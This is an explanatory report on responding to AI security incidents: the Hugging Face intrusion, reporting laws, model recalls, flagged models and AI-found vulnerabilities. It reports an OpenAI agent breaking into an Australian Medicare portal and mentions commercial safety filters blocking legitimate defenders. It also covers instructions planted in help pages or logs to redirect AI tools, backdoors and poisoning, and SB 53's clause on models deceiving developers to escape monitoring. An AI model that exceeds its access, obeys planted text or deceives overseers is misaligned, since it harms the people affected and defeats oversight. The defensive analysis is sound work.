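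Somebody also needs the authority to switch the assistant off. In the Coalition's example, an incident commander makes that decision and an AI engineer carries it out after consulting lawyers. Both need deputies who can act at night, since LiteLLM's malicious container images stayed online in October while staff woke the people who could remove them. The Coalition recommends quarterly discussion exercises, which would test whether the deputies know what to do.

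The travel company can't inspect the weights or server logs of the commercial model it uses, so its contract should state which records the provider will supply after an incident, and how quickly.

### Noticing the attack

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company's later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes thousands of small actions spread across short-lived environments. The intruder controlled them through ordinary public web services, so much of the traffic could have looked normal.

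Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder spread over a weekend, so this change would matter in a similar attack.

Attacks on a model's behaviour can be harder to recognise, because drift, a bad prompt or a faulty update can also cause wrong answers. The travel company could look for a model hash that isn't in any release record, or for actions that don't match the conversation, such as a cancellation nobody requested. Customers may notice a problem first. The Coalition recommends giving users, staff and suppliers a way to report problems, and those reports need to reach somebody who can tell a security incident from a service complaint.

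### Containing it without losing the evidence

If the assistant starts cancelling bookings without being asked, the engineers should first revoke its credential for the booking system, which stops the cancellations without destroying evidence. The assistant could still answer general questions while staff handle bookings, unless there are signs that it is also leaking data or giving harmful answers.

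The engineers should then copy the weights, adapter, prompts, help-page index and any stored conversation memory before changing them. Some containment steps the Coalition suggests, such as clearing an assistant's memory or deleting conversation histories, would otherwise erase evidence that investigators need.

The next step depends on how the attacker got in. If someone planted instructions in a help page, the engineers can remove that page from the index. If the attacker controls the server, the engineers have to isolate it. The Coalition also lists stricter filters and a lower temperature as short-term measures. These may reduce bad answers, but they don't remove an intruder's access.

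Revoking credentials also helped to identify the intruder at Hugging Face. Willison reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack.

### Analysing 17,000 events

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 records of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the later timeline. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face instead gave the full log to analysis agents built on language models, which reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

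Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, which required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked this material. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

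Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It doesn't see the episode as an argument against safety filters and has shared its experience with the providers. A provider could approve trusted defenders in advance so that their requests aren't blocked, but they would still have to send sensitive logs to another company during an incident.

The travel company already runs an open-weight model, but it shouldn't use that copy to investigate an attack that may have altered it. It could instead keep a separate model on an isolated machine. The Coalition warns that attackers can also target AI analysis tools, for example by leaving text in a log that the model might treat as an instruction. The analysing model therefore shouldn't hold credentials or be able to change anything. Staff should check its main findings against the original records, especially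 since Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its own analysis.

### Deciding whether to retrain

Retraining is expensive and often unnecessary. For the travel company, the decision depends on what the intruder did:

| What happened | What to do with the model |
|---|---|
| An intruder read credentials or customers' data | Keep the model and replace the credentials |
| An intruder copied the adapter | Keep the adapter, since retraining can't make the stolen copy secret again |
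| An intruder replaced or edited the weights | Restore files whose hashes match a release from before the intrusion |
| An intruder changed the help pages | Restore the pages and rebuild the index |
| Someone added bad examples to the fine-tuning data | Remove the examples and train a new adapter on the clean base model |
| Someone poisoned the base model before the company downloaded it | Choose another base model and train a new adapter for it |

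The Coalition's general advice is similar. It recommends removing poisoned data, returning to a secure version, and retraining if the incident involved training data. Its sample playbook for poisoned data is less helpful because it ends once an analyst has confirmed the poisoning.

To choose a safe version, engineers need to know when the intruder first got in, which may be long before anyone noticed. The recovered log of the Hugging Face attack starts on 9 July, so a backup from 11 July could contain the intruder's changes. If the travel company can't establish the date, it should restore the last release it can verify with a hash or signature from a system the intruder couldn't reach.

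Training the suspect adapter further on clean data would be cheaper than starting again, but backdoors often survive this. A new adapter is fairly quick to train, so the travel company can take the cautious option and start again. Retraining a large base model is much more expensive, so a developer that finds poison in the model's training data might reasonably restrict what the model can do while it measures the damage.

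Conversations from the incident can also contaminate the next model if they are used to fine-tune it. The travel company should exclude any conversation in which an attacker influenced the assistant. To do this, it needs a record of which conversations went into which dataset, and the Coalition recommends tracking this for all user input.

Before restoring full service, the engineers should repeat the original attack and confirm that it fails. They can then return permissions gradually, starting with the ability to look up bookings and leaving cancellations until last. These tests could still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which is another reason to replace a suspect model.

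### Who has to report, and how soon

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives them 15 days from discovery. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 15-day duty covers all frontier developers under the text, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as applying to large developers. The fines, which O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation, apply to large developers.

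The law defines an incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or injury. The definition also covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A thief could therefore copy a leading model's weights without creating a duty to report, if nobody was harmed.

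*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the law's threshold. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A lower threshold would give officials evidence from near misses, but also more reports to assess.

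*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. It covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

In the EU, the duty to report an AI incident depends largely on how an organisation uses AI and what data it holds. The Cloud Security Alliance points to Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include hiring and some medical devices. The NIS2 directive can apply when an AI incident disrupts essential services, and the DORA regulation when one disrupts financial firms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, whether or not AI is involved.

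| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases |
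| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | Data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so providers need to check which date applies to their system.

The travel company isn't a frontier developer, and a customer-service assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. But if a stranger reads its European customers' conversations, it may have only 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority. It won't know everything by then, but a company under any of these laws does better to send an incomplete report on time and clearly mark what it hasn't confirmed. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports.

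Reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't necessarily warn anyone else. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. A company that uses an affected model might not learn about the incident from those summaries in time to protect itself.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an email

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

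| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
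| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which helps explain why finding it took 54 days. The company then took another 29 days to send an email about it, a delay the review does not explain. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking so long.

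The new American deadlines might not have helped. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before the email. But these limits start at discovery, so they wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, and the reports would have gone to officials in California or New York, not Australia. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information, so the incident may have fallen outside personal data laws as well as California's definition.

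Services Australia also lost time because OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency itself had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them.

An organisation that discovers it has harmed another should telephone as well as write, and keep trying until somebody responsible confirms receipt. The travel company could publish a security address that staff check seven days a week. It also needs to keep its logs long enough for later reviews to find breaches. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, its August review might never have found a breach from June.

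### Recalling a model or dataset

After a hub disables a malicious repository, it can warn the people who already have copies only if it knows who they are. Hugging Face lets anyone download most public models without an account, so it has no contact details for many downloads. Gated models are an exception because users have to log in and share their contact details with the publisher, who could later warn them. Requiring this for every model would make recalls easier, but it would also end anonymous downloads and create large lists of who uses which models.

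A general announcement could reach some of the others. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's July disclosure asked whether there was a feed for future security incidents, and the page shows no reply.

Even a complete list of downloaders would miss people who got the model elsewhere, as with the malicious GGUF copy on Ollama. A search by hash finds exact copies under any name, but not quantised, converted or fine-tuned versions. Publishers have to trace those through provenance records, which are often missing. For a family with as many derived models as Qwen, a full recall is hardly possible.

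Datasets are even harder to recall. Deleting a poisoned dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, and those models' files may not name the dataset. The publisher can at least announce the bad version and its hash, so developers who keep training records can check whether they used it.

The travel company has to do much of this checking itself. Hugging Face's download library caches files locally by repository and commit, so the company can trace which machines fetched a bad version unless someone has cleared the cache. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends extending the tools that track software packages to cover Hugging Face, so that a company can search for both in one place. If malware from a download stole credentials on a machine with access to customers' data, it advises calling in lawyers and outside investigators immediately, because the theft may have started a legal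 deadline.

A publisher that withdraws a model should leave a notice at the old address listing the affected commits, the hashes and a safe replacement. An entry in a public vulnerability database would help more, since automated tools could then alert companies that never revisit the page.

### Using the incident to improve the system

The Coalition recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, and looking for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame. In an AI system, the prompts and files from the attack can become permanent tests, because a later model or a rewritten prompt might bring the weakness back even if nobody changes the code that fixed it. The Coalition also suggests using material from incidents to train models to resist similar attacks. The travel company should keep some examples out of that training so that its tests measure more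 than memorisation.

Other organisations can learn from the incident too, but early accounts often need correcting. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face added findings about customer content on 27 July and later corrected the attack's duration and its description of the datasets. Dubach considers the first notice appropriately cautious because it said the company was still assessing the effects on customers. Waiting for the final version would have delayed the advice that users replace their tokens.

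Companies can share such details voluntarily through several channels. The Frontier Model Forum lets leading developers exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, separately from any report the law requires. Smaller companies can use the public AI Incident Database. The travel company would first have to remove customers' personal details from its prompts and logs, and the Coalition says this extra work often discourages companies from sharing at all.

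## How widely the controls are used and how fast flaws are fixed

A warning about a dangerous model protects people only if they see and act on it. Hugging Face shows scanners' warnings beside model files, but developers often load a model from code without visiting its page. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how often flagged models appear in other people's software.

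The researchers took the names of 16,977 flagged models from Insights DB, which the security company Protect AI builds by scanning Hugging Face. The flags cover files that could run code when the model is loaded, files that could run code when it is used, and backdoors built into a model's architecture. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for each exact name. They also used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and searched the code of Spaces, public applications hosted by Hugging Face.

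| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

For example, Protect AI flagged a multilingual sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads because its pickle file could run code. The model's name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, including the one for Activepieces, a workflow tool that publishes container images built from that repository's code. 82 Spaces also refer to the model. Developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four have switched to safetensors. Scanners hadn't checked most of the 24, so someone who chose one might never learn of the warning on the original.

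### What a flag and a mention can show

The classifier's flag may be a false alarm. Qin and colleagues checked 21 "unsafe" labels by hand, and all of them appear to have been false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues relied on Protect AI's automatic labels, so their 16,977 models probably include many harmless ones.

A mention in code also doesn't prove that a program loads the model, let alone that an attacker has exploited it. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an estimate of possible exposure.

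### Loading without checking

The researchers also examined how developers use flagged models. They traced the model's name through the code in 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories, then used software to find recurring patterns. Some programs pass the name directly to a loading function. Others store it in a variable first, pass it through a function the developer wrote, or load the model only under certain conditions.

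None of the patterns included a hash check, a signature check or any other test of where the model came from. Their conditions covered practical matters, such as whether the computer already had a copy. The software kept only the 50 most common patterns for each framework, so it could have missed unusual projects that check models. Some companies may also verify models in a separate step before this code runs. But if checks in the loading code were common, some should have appeared among these patterns.

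The researchers found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that made the flag relevant, and judged 553 of them unsafe. The 553 figure probably overstates the danger because it includes programs that don't mention a safety setting, and recent versions of PyTorch protect some of those with a restricted loader by default. The 48 places where developers explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true are harder to excuse.

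Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings in the download functions. Many frameworks fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so a warning there would reach developers who never open a model's page. Python developers already have tools such as pip-audit that report known flaws in their packages. But scanners raise many false alarms, so developers could learn to ignore the warnings if every flagged model triggered one.

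### Problems that developers can't solve

The earlier study of security discussions by Nguyen and colleagues, which found mostly software problems, also recorded the solutions that developers proposed. The researchers sorted the 753 posts into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution:

| Part of the system | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
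| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

These are counts of suggestions, so they don't show how many problems anyone fixed. Even so, there are clearly too few solutions for models and data. Developers who worried about a model's behaviour mostly rewrote prompts or filtered its output, which doesn't change the weights. The few solutions for data were to remove personal details before training or block sensitive information in answers, neither of which would remove poisoned examples from a dataset.

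The sample gives extra weight to discussions about models. GitHub supplied 97% of all the discussions, but the researchers drew nearly half of their sample from Hugging Face, where people mainly discuss models. Software problems still dominated the sample. The total of 312,868 discussions is too high, because a classifier selected most of them and about 13% of those the researchers checked weren't about security. The researchers removed the irrelevant discussions from the sample but couldn't do so for the whole collection.

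Only 320 of the discussions referred to an entry in CVE, the main public list of vulnerabilities. Many of the others were about ordinary malfunctions, which don't belong there. But CVE is also poorly suited to problems such as bad model behavior, so a company that watches only CVE alerts will miss them.

### What companies say about their own controls

Company surveys give mixed results, and most of their sponsors sell security products. The Purple Book Community, a group of security leaders, and the security software company ArmorCode surveyed more than 650 senior security leaders in North America and Europe. According to Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026), 90% said they had visibility into their organisation's AI, but 59% had confirmed or suspected that staff used AI without approval. At least 49% must have given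 both answers (90 + 59 − 100), so "visibility" can't mean a complete inventory.

A survey for Saviynt, which sells access-management software, produced a very different figure. Çıtak (2026) reports that 92% of 235 senior security leaders at large companies lacked full visibility into their AI identities, the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. Only 16% said they governed AI tools' access to core business systems effectively. The 92% figure is compatible with the earlier result, since a company can know which AI assistants it runs without knowing every credential they hold.

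Snyk sells tools for finding flaws in code. Its *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) covers 1.39 million repositories from more than 3,000 business accounts. It reports that, besides models, the AI in use includes tools, datasets and frameworks that most inventories leave out. Snyk's customers may pay more attention to security than other companies do, so other companies' inventories could have larger gaps.

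There is little survey evidence on how many organisations verify model signatures. The best substitute is the study of loading code, which suggests that few open-source developers verify them.

There is more evidence on preparing for incidents. ISACA, a professional association that offers training and certificates in security and auditing, found that 71% of organisations had not run an AI incident response exercise (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Yet DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* reports that 86% of respondents had formal or informal processes for revoking compromised AI systems. DigiCert sells digital certificates, which organisations can revoke, so it has a commercial interest in revocation. An informal process may be just one engineer who knows which key to cancel. A written list can also fail, as it did when LiteLLM's master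 key was left unrevoked.

Security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu ran an opt-in survey that over 300 security professionals completed. In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) says respondents most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools they already had, and least often with products made for AI. Starting with existing tools is sensible if most problems are in ordinary software. Zeltser advises companies to check what those tools miss. For example, a package scanner may not cover weights or datasets.

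### How many reported flaws get fixed

AI can now find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software and keeps a public ledger of them. The ledger first shows only a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the details.

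VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in the ledger were marked as fixed on 2 November. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but weren't marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings but about 4% of the 5,083 that had reached maintainers. The second percentage is fairer, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about.

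Anthropic's own dashboard gives a higher number of fixes for the same date:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. The choice of counting method also changes the trend. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. By November, the number of entries marked as fixed had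 risen by 15 and the dashboard figure by 208.

Even 12% may understate how well maintainers are doing, because many had probably had little time to fix the flaws reported to them. The ledger listed about 2,300 findings as reported or fixed in September and 5,083 in November. A better measure would follow all the flaws reported in one month and count how many were fixed within, say, 90 days. But a released fix doesn't help a company that hasn't installed it, and Anthropic (2026) cautions that its count doesn't show how widely fixes have been installed.

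### Why repair is slower than discovery

Checking candidate flaws is the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Many confirmed flaws were also still unreported. Anthropic has therefore sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all of them.

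This leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic reports on its dashboard that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only findings reviewed by outside firms and includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. One project's experience can't establish the true rate for other projects, but it shows why maintainers may not hurry.

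Severity ratings add to the problem. Of the findings that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. A maintainer who finds that many "critical" reports are minor has less reason to treat the next one as urgent.

More careful reporting may raise the repair rate. KIberblick runs its own small AI search and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. It checks each finding before reporting it and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. The comparison is loose because KIberblick is judging its own work and may have chosen more responsive projects.

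AI can write fixes too, but they need checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Both models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a maintainer who accepts such a patch without close review could mark a flaw as fixed when it isn't. The six flaws were unusually complex, and newer models may do better.

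### Whether every flaw needs a quick fix

A low repair rate matters less because attackers ignore most flaws. They exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, or roughly 1,400 of the more than 100,000 recorded this year, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, fewer than the six or so that the general rate would suggest.

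VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. It could also mean that maintainers fixed some of them before attackers noticed, or that attackers haven't had time to use the newest ones. Researchers can count only the attacks they detect, so the true shares are probably higher.

The 1.4% is an average over all software, and the risk adds up for a company with many vulnerabilities. Suppose researchers record 200 vulnerabilities a year in the travel company's software, each with a 1.4% chance of exploitation. About three would be exploited somewhere, and the chance of at least one is 94% (1 − 0.986²⁰⁰). The company can't know in advance which ones, and an exposed AI server may be attacked within hours.

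Ranking the fixes makes more sense than treating all 200 as emergencies. Flaws that attackers are known to be using come first, along with flaws in programs that strangers can reach or that hold keys, such as the gateway. A flaw in an internal reporting tool can usually wait for the next regular update. Many organisations are slow to fix even the urgent flaws. The typical time to patch an exploited vulnerability is three months, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine citing Moody's.
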